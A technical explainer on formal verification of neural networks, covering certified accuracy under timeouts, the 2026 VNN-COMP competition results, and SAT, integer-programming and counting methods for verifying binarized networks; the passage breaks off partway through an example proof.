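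When a verifier runs out of time, running a second tool may be a better use of computation than extending the limit. On the CIFAR-10 networks, with an hour per property, Neurify solved 915 properties and another tool, VeriNet, solved 841. Running both tools for half an hour each per property solved 963. Combining results is safe as long as both tools are sound, because a property needs only one proof.

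### Certified accuracy when some images time out

Take an invented example with 100 test images and a fixed radius.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| The network picks the wrong class | 10 |
| The attack finds a counterexample | 25 |
| Bounds alone prove robustness | 50 |
| Branch and bound proves robustness | 10 |
| The time limit runs out | 5 |

The network classifies 90 images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 60 of them, so certified accuracy is 60%. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and is robust on, whether or not anyone can prove it. It could be anywhere from 60% to 65%, since the results don't show whether the network is robust on the five images that timed out.

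Leaving the timeouts out of the calculation gives 60/95, or about 63%, and counting them as robust gives 65%. Both figures are close to the certified accuracy of 60%, but the gap grows as the tools get weaker. Suppose someone forgets to run the attack, and branch and bound then times out on all 25 images that have counterexamples. With 30 timeouts, leaving them out gives 60/70, or 86%, and counting them as robust gives 90%. The network hasn't changed, and certified accuracy is still 60%. With a sound verifier, a weaker tool or a shorter time limit can only lower certified accuracy, so a poor run can't overstate the network's robustness.

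Some published results give the verified share of correctly classified images only, which in this example is 60/90, or 67%. If the 100 images were drawn at random, the small sample also gives the 60% result a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, which is larger than the uncertainty from the timeouts.

Timeouts can decide which of two networks looks more robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, one a wider version of the other. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows.

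| | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Certified accuracy with timeouts left out | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Certified accuracy with timeouts counted as robust | 72.6% | 74.6% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, 66.0% against 60.3% for the wide network. Leaving out the timeouts makes the two look equal, and counting them as robust puts the wide network ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and the figure that counts timeouts as robust. These ranges overlap, so the results show that the standard network is easier to verify but not that it is more robust. A useful report therefore gives the number of timeouts and the time limit alongside certified accuracy.

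Reducing the number of timeouts takes a lot of computation. These two networks belong to a group of six, for which α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts alone took nearly 35 days of running time.

### How the 2026 competition worked

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the main public comparison of verifiers. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, the regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had another 245. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it.

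The organisers ran all thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten tools used a machine with a GPU and 32 processor cores, and three used one with 64 cores and no GPU. Benchmark proposers set the time limits, which averaged about 141 seconds in the regular track, and tools earned no bonus for speed. The organisers measured how long each tool took to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjusted its limits accordingly.

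For each instance, a tool received 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received a proportional score, with zero as the minimum. A tool's final score was the sum of its benchmark scores, so a benchmark with 18 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now the input must lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot override another tool's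 "unsat".

### Results

The table gives five of the thirteen tools, with results for the regular track.

| Place | Tool | Score | Verified | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. In 2026 it won the extended track too, with Vibecheck again second.

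Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and slope optimisation, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. It had the best or joint best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Wehbe and Bak also helped to enter nnenum, their group's older tool, which came eleventh.

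This is strong evidence that an AI coding agent, directed by specialists, can quickly produce a verifier close to the best in the field. The specialists' contribution is hard to separate from the agent's. Bak has worked on verifiers for years, and the project could test against public benchmarks from earlier competitions.

SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is deliberately minimal. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the property. It has no branch and bound and ran without a GPU, but it still solved 1,551 instances, about half the winner's 3,164.

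SuperSimple falsified 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN but verified only 27% as many. Simple attacks therefore find most of the known counterexamples, but most proofs need stronger methods than a single set of bounds. The 27% would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of images, because some benchmark proposers removed the properties that simple bounds could verify. SuperSimple verified nothing on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which was filtered this way. On a malware-classification benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than the winner.

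### What the ranking does not measure

Developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. In 2025 they chose their settings before the final test sets became public, so they could prepare for the networks and the type of property, but not always for the exact images. NNV's developers choose its method separately for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include less tuning.

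In König's results with default settings, α,β-CROWN solved 1,828 of the 2,500 properties of CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, while a rival called BaDNB solved 2,332. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB solved 1,188. Someone with a new network may therefore get much less from the winning tool than its competition score suggests, at least without help from its developers.

The people who build the tools also run much of the contest. VNN-COMP's website lists Bak as one of its two general chairs, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. There is little sign that this helped α,β-CROWN win. It had the best or joint best score on all 17 of the other benchmarks, and it lost points only on its own team's benchmarks, finishing 56 short of a perfect 2,400. The organisers also publish the results and scoring scripts, so anyone can check the scores.

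The scoring can make small differences look large. α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 38.9 of those came from one traffic-sign benchmark, where it solved 14 more instances. Wrong answers reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on two benchmarks, which is why it finished behind PyRAT despite verifying more properties. Agate came last with a score of zero, partly because a late bug made it write invalid counterexample files.

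Tools that support few kinds of network also rank lower than their performance on those networks would suggest. Bright came seventh overall because it entered only 11 benchmarks, but its average score on them was 91. On TinyImageNet it solved 140 instances, compared with 110 for PyRAT, which came third. Anyone choosing a verifier will learn more from the results on the benchmark most like their own network than from the overall ranking.

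## Translating a binarized network into logic

Most tools in the competition compute bounds on the real numbers that a network can output. In a binarized neural network (BNN), nearly all the weights and hidden values are either +1 or −1. Each hidden neuron therefore outputs a single bit, and a program can instead rewrite the whole network exactly as a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, which decides whether some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies a formula, can then search for a counterexample.

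### Why people binarize networks

In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) trained networks with binary weights and activations. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the sign function, which returns +1 if the total is zero or more and −1 otherwise.

Binarized networks are attractive mainly because they run efficiently on small devices. A one-bit weight takes a thirty-second of the memory of an ordinary 32-bit weight, and fetching weights from memory typically uses more energy than the arithmetic. The product of two one-bit values is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, so a chip only has to compare bits and count the matches instead of multiplying. On one kind of reprogrammable chip, a 32-bit multiplier takes up about 200 logic blocks, while the gate that compares two bits takes up one.

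Binarization usually reduces accuracy. On MNIST, the best BNN that Courbariaux and colleagues trained had an error rate of 0.96%, compared with 0.94% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the error rates were 10.15% and 7.62%. *How to train accurate BNNs for embedded systems?* (2022) still describes the accuracy gap as substantial.

### Training through a step function

Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on how a small change in it affects the error. The sign function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a small change almost never alters its output, and the gradient cannot be used to adjust the weights.

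The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. When the training program computes gradients, it treats the sign function as having slope 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and slope 0 elsewhere. It also keeps a real-valued copy of every weight, limited to the range −1 to 1. The network uses the signs of these copies as its weights, and training updates the copies. A copy that starts at 0.02 and receives three updates of −0.01 ends at −0.01, so the binary weight flips from +1 to −1. *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021) explains that only the binary weights are needed after training.

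The zero slope also affects attacks. Unmodified projected gradient descent gets a zero gradient almost everywhere on a BNN, so it never leaves its starting point. An attacker can use the straight-through estimator here too, but its directions are only approximate.

### From a neuron to a whole-number threshold

Real numbers remain in one part of a trained BNN. Between the weighted sum and the sign function there is normally a batch normalisation step, which rescales each neuron's total. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number α and adds another, γ. If s is the sum of the inputs times their weights and b is the bias, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

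α·(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

Narodytska and colleagues observed that all these real numbers fold into one threshold. If α is positive, the condition is equivalent to

s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α.

The left side is a sum of +1s and −1s, so it is a whole number. Rounding the right side up to a whole number C therefore never changes the neuron's output. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the right side is rounded down. (Their paper rounds down in this case but forgets to reverse the inequality.)

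The next step turns the sum into a count. Suppose k of the neuron's n inputs have the same sign as their weights. Then s = k − (n − k) = 2k − n, and the condition s ≥ C becomes

k ≥ (n + C)/2.

Rounding up again gives the final threshold, D. Now let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. An input matches a weight of +1 when it is true and a weight of −1 when it is false. So the neuron is true exactly when at least D of its literals are true, where each literal is an input or its negation. This is a reified cardinality constraint. "Cardinality" refers to the count, and "reified" means that a variable records whether the count reaches the threshold.

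In one example, a neuron has weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, μ = −0.1, σ = 2, α = 0.12 and γ = 0.1. The right side of the inequality is about −1.27, so C = −1 and D = 1. The neuron, including its five real-valued parameters, reduces to the statement "x1 is true or x2 is false".

### One neuron in six clauses

For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1, a bias of 0 and no batch normalisation has n = 3 and C = 0, so D is 1.5 rounded up to 2. The output y is true exactly when at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 are true, where ¬ means "not".

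SAT solvers normally take a list of clauses, and this neuron needs six:

- ¬y or x1 or ¬x2
- ¬y or x1 or x3
- ¬y or ¬x2 or x3
- y or ¬x1 or x2
- y or ¬x1 or ¬x3
- y or x2 or ¬x3

If y is true, the first three clauses require at least one literal in every pair to be true, so at most one literal can be false. The last three require y to be true if any two literals are true.

The Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ, is a natural measure of perturbation for binary inputs, and Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use it to define robustness. When x1 is true, x2 is false and x3 is true, all three literals are true. Flipping one bit leaves two true literals, so y stays true, but flipping two leaves only one, so y becomes false. For this input, the neuron is therefore robust at Hamming distance 1 but not at distance 2.

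A SAT solver reaches the same answer by assuming that y is false. The last three clauses then require at least two of the literals to be false. At distance 1, at most one literal can be false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. At distance 2, the solver finds a counterexample, such as the input with all three bits false.

The threshold depends on which values represent the bits. Yang and colleagues use 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, which would give a threshold of 1 for the same weights and bias. A translation that mixes the two conventions would therefore describe a different neuron.

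### Counting without listing every combination

Writing clauses directly soon becomes impossible. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, this method needs about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter instead, which adds variables that keep a running count. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. Either the first i − 1 literals already include j true ones, or they include j − 1 and literal i is also true:

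r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (literal i and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

The neuron's output is the last of these variables, r(n, D). For the three-input neuron, the counter gives

y = (x1 and ¬x2) or (x3 and (x1 or ¬x2)).

Each use of the rule takes four clauses, and a neuron needs roughly n × D counting variables. The neuron with 100 inputs needs about 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses. A solver can handle that, but a network has many such neurons. The networks that Narodytska and colleagues tested had only 500 neurons in their hidden layers, but the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 3 million and 12 million. Yang and colleagues avoid this growth with a solver that handles cardinality constraints directly.

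### Adding the perturbation set and the changed class

The formula for robustness joins three conditions. The first defines the perturbation set, in which each pixel's grey level changes by at most ε and stays within the valid range. Grey levels are whole numbers, so a few bits can represent each change. The second condition encodes the network, and the third requires the predicted class to differ from the correct one.

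To make the formulas smaller, Narodytska and colleagues put a layer at the front of the network that turns each greyscale pixel into one bit. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most small changes to a pixel then have no effect. If a pixel has level 120 and its bit flips at 122, a radius of 1 leaves the bit fixed, while a radius of 3 lets it take either value. The rest of the network receives only the bits, so the perturbation set can be described by listing the bits that can change.

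The output layer produces whole-number or real scores instead of bits, but comparing two classes can still be written as a cardinality constraint. Subtracting one class's weights from the other's gives 0 where they agree and +2 or −2 where they differ, so the constraint only involves the inputs whose weights differ. To check robustness, the solver only has to look for an input for which some other class scores higher than the correct one, without ranking all ten digits.

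The same encoding can check whether two networks, such as a compressed network and its original, make the same predictions. The formula constrains the networks to have the same input but different predictions. If it is unsatisfiable, the networks agree on every valid input.

### The first robustness experiments

Narodytska and colleagues tested this encoding on MNIST and on two harder versions of it, one with rotated digits and one with patches of photographs as backgrounds. They chose 200 correctly classified images from each dataset and allowed 300 seconds per property.

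Another method, a guided search, splits the formula after the first block of the network. One solver proposes a perturbation and the bits that the first block would output. A second solver checks whether those bits can lead to a wrong class. If they can't, it identifies a subset of the bits that is enough to rule out a wrong class, and the first solver excludes every perturbation that produces that subset. The search ends when it finds a counterexample or no perturbations remain. The table shows how many of the 200 properties each method settled, with integer programming as a comparison.

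| Images | Radius in grey levels | SAT solver | Guided search | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 | 198 | 170 |
| Photograph backgrounds | 1 | 191 | 191 | 143 |
| Photograph backgrounds | 5 | 104 | 116 | 70 |

These totals combine proofs with counterexamples, so a high solve rate does not mean that the network was robust. On the first two sets the solvers settled more properties at the larger radius, probably because counterexamples were easier to find. The paper gives separate figures only for the photograph backgrounds, where the guided search proved robustness for 138 images at radius 1, 21 at radius 3 and 4 at radius 5. The networks' accuracy was also modest, at 95.7% on MNIST and about 70% on the two harder sets.

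### Sharing counts between neurons

In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) independently translated BNNs into digital circuits and used hardware-verification tools to turn the circuits into SAT formulas. Their main improvement was to reuse computations that neurons in the same layer share. If ten neurons have the same weights on the same 30 inputs, the circuit can count how many of those inputs match the weights once instead of ten times, which saves 9 × 30 = 270 comparisons.

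Finding the best set of shared counts is NP-hard, so they use a greedy method. They also prove that a polynomial-time method for getting arbitrarily close to the best saving would yield a randomised SAT algorithm that runs in 2^(n^ε) steps for any small ε, which is faster than any known SAT algorithm.

The experiments used digit and traffic-sign networks with three hidden layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons. Within a 90-minute limit, the solver answered 12 of 13 queries with sharing and 7 without it. On the largest network, the solver answered all four queries in under ten minutes each with sharing, but ran out of memory on all four without it.

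The queries tested whether any input at all, including meaningless noise, could give two classes high scores at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". This is a different property from local robustness. The method found such inputs for ten of the twelve queries, including all four on the largest network, which had 3,000 hidden neurons, but the largest network for which it proved a property had 1,500.

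### Integer programming

A cardinality constraint can also go to a solver as two linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, known as pseudo-Boolean constraints. For the three-input neuron, with 1 for true and 0 for false, they are

- x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 2y
- x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≤ 1 + 2y.

This avoids the millions of counting variables, but the constraints become weak once the solver relaxes y to any value between 0 and 1. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, y should be 0 when 49 literals are true, but the relaxed constraints allow any value up to 0.98. The solver therefore has to split into many cases.

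Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tighten the constraints one layer at a time. They first find and fix neurons whose output is constant across the perturbation set. They then find pairs of neurons whose outputs cannot take some combination of values, such as both being true, and add an inequality for each pair. They also make the rival class a variable in a single problem instead of solving a separate problem for each rival class (nine for MNIST).

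The tests covered nine MNIST networks with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons and had a one-hour time limit. The full method solved 431 of 445 problems, compared with 376 for the same single-problem formulation without the extra constraints. The geometric mean of the number of cases the solver examined fell from about 9,200 to about 7. Most of the tests limited the L1 norm, the sum of the changes to all pixels. On the largest network, the average verifiable radius rose from 2.17 to 3.88, still less than the change from turning four pixels from black to white.

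Integer programming can handle different norms with little extra work, whereas SAT encodings have mostly dealt with L∞ perturbations. The 2017 comparison favoured SAT but used a much simpler integer program, and Kim and Luedtke did not compare their method with a SAT solver. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) compared BNN verification with leading verifiers for full-precision networks, using MNIST and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. They concluded that faster verification might justify the difficulty of training a BNN.

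### Decision diagrams and polynomials

A binary decision diagram is a graph that tests the input bits one at a time and ends at "true" or "false". Partial inputs share a node when the output depends on the remaining bits in the same way. In the three-input neuron, this happens when exactly one of the first two literals is true, whichever one it is, so the diagram needs only four test nodes to cover all eight possible inputs.

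The finished diagram makes it easy to count the inputs that change y. Of the seven inputs within Hamming distance 2 of the example input, three do. Kim and Luedtke cite Shih and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2021), who count misclassified inputs this way. However, a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A SAT solver doesn't need the diagram to decide whether any counterexample exists.

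Polynomial optimisation describes the bits with equations. A variable is +1 or −1 exactly when its square is 1. The three-input neuron, written with these values, satisfies

y² = 1 and y·(x1 − x2 + x3) ≥ 0.

The sum in brackets is odd and therefore never zero, so y must have the same sign as the sum. A semidefinite relaxation of these products, like those for ReLU networks, bounds the margin without splitting into cases. A negative bound is again inconclusive.

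### Networks that are only partly binarized

A purely Boolean formula is poorly suited to a network that also has real-valued layers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu et al., 2020) therefore extends Marabou to handle the sign function. Each sign neuron has two cases, since it outputs −1 if its input is negative and +1 otherwise. Marabou can combine these cases with ReLUs and other layers in the same network.

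To avoid splitting every neuron, they enclose the step in a trapezoid, just as a triangle encloses a ReLU. In one of their examples, the network takes an x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two sign neurons, whose inputs are 3x + 1 and −4x + 2. Intervals alone give a lower bound of −2 on the sum, and the trapezoids raise it to −8/9. The true minimum is 0 because the two neurons never output −1 for the same x. The first does so only when x is below −1/3, and the second only when x is above 1/2.

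On an MNIST network with 90% accuracy, the tool solved 458 of 500 robustness queries within 5,000 seconds each. But half of those queries used a radius of 1 or more on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A radius that large covers every valid image, so the network could not be robust.

Their second experiment is more informative. It used a small XNOR-Net, a design that mixes binarized and ordinary layers, to classify pictures of clothing with 71% accuracy. At radii from 0.05 to 0.3, the tool solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each, proving robustness in 138 and finding counterexamples in 65. Proofs took 9 seconds on average and counterexamples about 22 minutes, which suggests that running a good attack first would have saved a lot of time.

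### Why the general problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a BNN has a counterexample is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks, so binarization does not remove the worst-case difficulty. Cheng and colleagues proved this in 2017. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) gives a proof that builds logic gates out of neurons.

The problem is in NP because a counterexample is a list of bits, and anyone can check it by running the network once. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, translate a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network, again with +1 for true and −1 for false:

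- Negation: give the input a weight of −1.
- A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3: sign(q1 + q2 + q3 + 2). If all three are −1, the total is −1 and so is the output. Otherwise the total is at least 1 and the output is +1.
- The whole formula: add up the m clause outputs, subtract m − 1 and take the sign. If every clause outputs +1, the total is 1. A single −1 lowers it to −1.

The last gate outputs +1 only if all its inputs are +1. (Goyal and Dutta's text has a misprint here and gives the output as −1 in both cases.) The network therefore outputs +1 for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

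We can turn this into a robustness question by picking any assignment. If it satisfies the formula, the 3-SAT problem is solved. If not, the network outputs −1 for that assignment, and a counterexample among all possible inputs exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### An easy case: a patch of one colour

Goyal and Dutta also studied occlusion, in which a rectangle covers part of the image. The problem is still NP-complete if each pixel in the rectangle can take its own value, because the rectangle may cover the whole image, leaving every input free. If the rectangle has a uniform colour, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

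When the rectangle's position is fixed and its grey level is c, each neuron in the first hidden layer receives a total of the form mc + q, where m and q are constants. As c increases, this total crosses zero at most once, so the neuron's output switches at most once. A first layer with 200 neurons therefore has at most 200 switching points, which divide the range of c into at most 201 intervals. Within each interval, the first layer's output bits stay the same, so the later layers' outputs do too. Running the network at each switching point and once in each interval therefore covers every possible output for that position in at most 401 runs. The verifier repeats this for every position, and there are no more positions than pixels.

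The published algorithm tests too few colours. It tests each switching point and one value below the lowest, which is enough only if every neuron switches from −1 to +1 as c increases. A neuron with the total 1 − c outputs +1 at c = 1 and −1 just above it, so the algorithm can miss a counterexample between two switching points or above the last one. Also testing a value inside every interval corrects this, and the algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

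For 8-bit grey images, an even simpler method is to try all 256 levels. A 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions on an MNIST image, so a complete check takes 147,456 runs of the network. The theorem matters more when colours can take any real value. It relies on the sign function being constant on each side of its jump. In a ReLU network, the hidden values keep changing between the first layer's switching points, so later layers can add new switching points.

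## Solving, counting and checking proofs for binarized networks

Most of the variables in a BNN's clause formula exist only to track each neuron's running count. The solver has to set them one after another to get a result that a simple tally would give. For a neuron with n inputs and a threshold of k, one more compact encoding, the cardinality network, reduces the extra variables from about n × k to the order of n × (log k)², but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found that it was not consistently faster.

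### Putting the count inside the solver

Jia and Rinard changed the solver instead of the encoding. Their MiniSatCS extends the SAT solver MiniSat to accept each neuron as a single constraint, in which the output y is true exactly when at least k of n literals are true. It keeps count of the true and false literals and applies four rules.

From the inputs to the output:

- If k literals are true, y must be true.
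- If n − k + 1 literals are false, y must be false.

From the output back to the inputs:

- If y is true and n − k literals are false, all the others must be true.
- If y is false and k − 1 literals are true, all the others must be false.

For the three-input neuron from the previous section, y is true exactly when at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 are true. If y is false, at most one of these literals can be true, so once the solver sets x1 to true, ¬x2 and x3 must both be false.

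To learn from conflicts, a SAT solver needs a clause that justifies each deduction. MiniSatCS writes these clauses only when it needs them. In this example, they are "y or ¬x1 or x2" and "y or ¬x1 or ¬x3", two of the six clauses that define the neuron.

On a small convolutional MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.002 seconds per image on average, while MiniSat took 2.2 seconds on the clause version. On a larger network, MiniSatCS averaged 0.66 seconds and MiniSat averaged 226 seconds. RoundingSat, a solver that works directly with pseudo-Boolean inequalities, took 34 seconds on the larger network.

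### Training a network for the solver

When Jia and Rinard trained the larger network on MNIST to resist attacks, the new solver, MiniSatCS, still ran out of time on 26 of 40 test images, with an hour for each. So they also made three changes to the training.

The first concerns sparsity. A weight of zero removes a literal from a constraint, so earlier researchers had set small weights to zero. On the small MNIST network, this removed 81% of the weights, but most came from one large fully connected layer. The first convolutional layer lost only 16%. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each weight kept in that first layer appears in up to 196 constraints.

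Jia and Rinard's method, BinMask, gives every weight a trainable number called a mask and sets the weight to zero whenever its mask is negative. Training pushes positive masks towards zero, which tends to eliminate the less useful weights in every layer. Total sparsity hardly changed, at 84%, but each layer was now between 83% and 92% sparse. The average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy from 97.6% to 97.4%.

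The training also lowers the neurons' thresholds. MiniSatCS stores each neuron in the equivalent form "at most b literals are true", where b is the threshold. If a neuron has 300 literals and b is 3, four true literals determine its output. If b is 150, the solver needs the values of at least 150 literals to determine the output. The training therefore penalizes every b above 5. On the larger MNIST network, the average b fell from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005.

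Low bounds reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.3% on MNIST and from 53.9% to 35.2% on CIFAR-10. Some of the CIFAR-10 loss was a trade for robustness, since the share of images on which PGD failed rose from 15% to 25%.

Finally, Jia and Rinard changed the gradients used in training. The usual straight-through estimator has a slope of either 1 or 0, and PGD gets no information from neurons where the slope is 0. This makes PGD a weak attack, and a network trained against it learns to resist only weak attacks. For a neuron with input r, they instead used the slope 1 − tanh²(αr), which falls off smoothly and never reaches zero. They chose α to make PGD succeed as often as possible. In the last ten epochs, they also trained on counterexamples that MiniSatCS found where PGD had failed.

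| Slope used in training (CIFAR-10, radius 8/255) | Accuracy | PGD fails | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Smooth, α = 1 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Smooth, α tuned | 35.2% | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Smooth, α tuned, with solver's counterexamples | 35.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

Exact verification shows that the network in the third row is robust on nearly twice as many images as the one in the first row, although the two look almost equally robust when judged by PGD alone.

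### The 2020 results

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with real-valued networks of the same design, using figures Xiao and colleagues published in 2019. The table gives the results for the larger design. Times are averages per image and include building the formula.

| Images and radius | BNN accuracy | BNN verified | BNN time | Real-valued accuracy | Real-valued verified | Real-valued time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
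| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s |

Across both designs, verifying the BNNs was 338 to 2,441 times faster than verifying the real-valued networks. The times come from different experiments, but differences in hardware could hardly explain a gap that large. Much of the gap comes from preparation time, because the method for real-valued networks had to compute bounds on the hidden neurons for every image, whereas a BNN's constraints can be reused.

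The BNN's accuracy lead on MNIST at radius 0.3 is misleading because the real-valued verifier timed out on 24% of the images. A smaller real-valued network with few timeouts reached 80.7%. No BNN query in the table timed out, so the BNN figures are the networks' true robust accuracy.

Rounding also helped the BNNs on MNIST. They round each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a multiple of 0.61 before the first layer. At radius 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which still rounds to zero, so the black background of a digit reaches the first layer unchanged. The proofs are valid because the rounding is part of the network, but harder images have no such blank background.

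Exact results can reverse a ranking based on attacks. At a radius of 2/255, PGD attacks failed on 38.2% of images for the CIFAR-10 network trained at that radius and on 32.5% for the one trained at 8/255, which suggests that the first network is clearly more robust. The verified figures were 30.5% and 31.2%, which put the second network slightly ahead.

Logic also makes it easy to express more complicated properties. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image if they disagree, so a successful attack has to make both give the same wrong answer. At radius 0.3, attacks could succeed on 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone. The solver took 0.003 seconds per image.

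### Counting the counterexamples

A yes-or-no answer is less useful when most answers are "no". Of the 960 robustness problems on BNNs that Yang and colleagues used, 835 had a counterexample. Quantitative verification instead measures how many inputs in the perturbation set break the property. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) motivates this approach by noting that a few counterexamples may be acceptable for a neural network, unlike for a conventional program.

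If up to five bits of a 100-bit input may flip, the perturbation set contains 79,375,496 inputs. If 8,000 of them change the network's decision, the failure rate is about 0.01%. This rate is informative when the flips come from random sensor faults, but it gives little reassurance against an attacker, who needs only one of the 8,000 inputs.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that translates a BNN and a property into clauses and estimates the number of solutions. Besides robustness, NPAQ can measure how often a network treats people unfairly or how often a hidden trigger planted in training works. In the experiments, each formula had a time limit of 24 hours. BDD4BNN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, uses decision diagrams to count solutions exactly.

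NPAQ's estimates come from ApproxMC, an approximate counter. ApproxMC picks some of the formula's bits at random and adds a parity constraint, which requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true, also chosen at random. About half of the solutions satisfy it. ApproxMC keeps adding such constraints until few enough solutions remain to list. If 40 remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2¹² = 163,840. ApproxMC repeats the process and takes the median estimate.

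The guarantee has two parameters, a tolerance ε (not the radius here) and an error probability δ. If the true count is N, the estimate lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If there were 9,000 counterexamples, the estimate would fall between 5,000 and 16,200 at least 80% of the time.

The estimate is loose, but it holds however rare the counterexamples are. If only one of the 79 million inputs were a counterexample, a million random samples would have about a 1 in 80 chance of including it.

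### Proofs that another program can check

MiniSatCS gives no evidence for an "unsat" answer. Ordinary SAT solvers can write out a proof, which is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction, with each clause following from earlier ones. The standard formats have no step for a deduction made by counting literals, so a solver with built-in neurons can't use them.

Yang and colleagues added that step. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, handles clauses, neurons and parity constraints directly, which also makes it suitable for counting. They illustrate its proofs with the three-input neuron used above. Suppose that y is false, that the clauses "x1 or ¬x2" and "¬x1 or x3" hold, and that an odd number of x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 must be true. The proof that this is impossible runs as follows:

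1. Since y is false, x1 and x3 cannot both be true. This gives the clause "¬x1 or ¬x3".
2. For the same reason, ¬x2 and x3 cannot both be true, which gives "x2 or ¬x3".
3. If x3 were true, x1 would be false and x2 true, which breaks "x1 or ¬x2". So x3 is false.
4. By "¬x1 or x3", x1 is false.
5. By "x1 or ¬x2", x2 is false.
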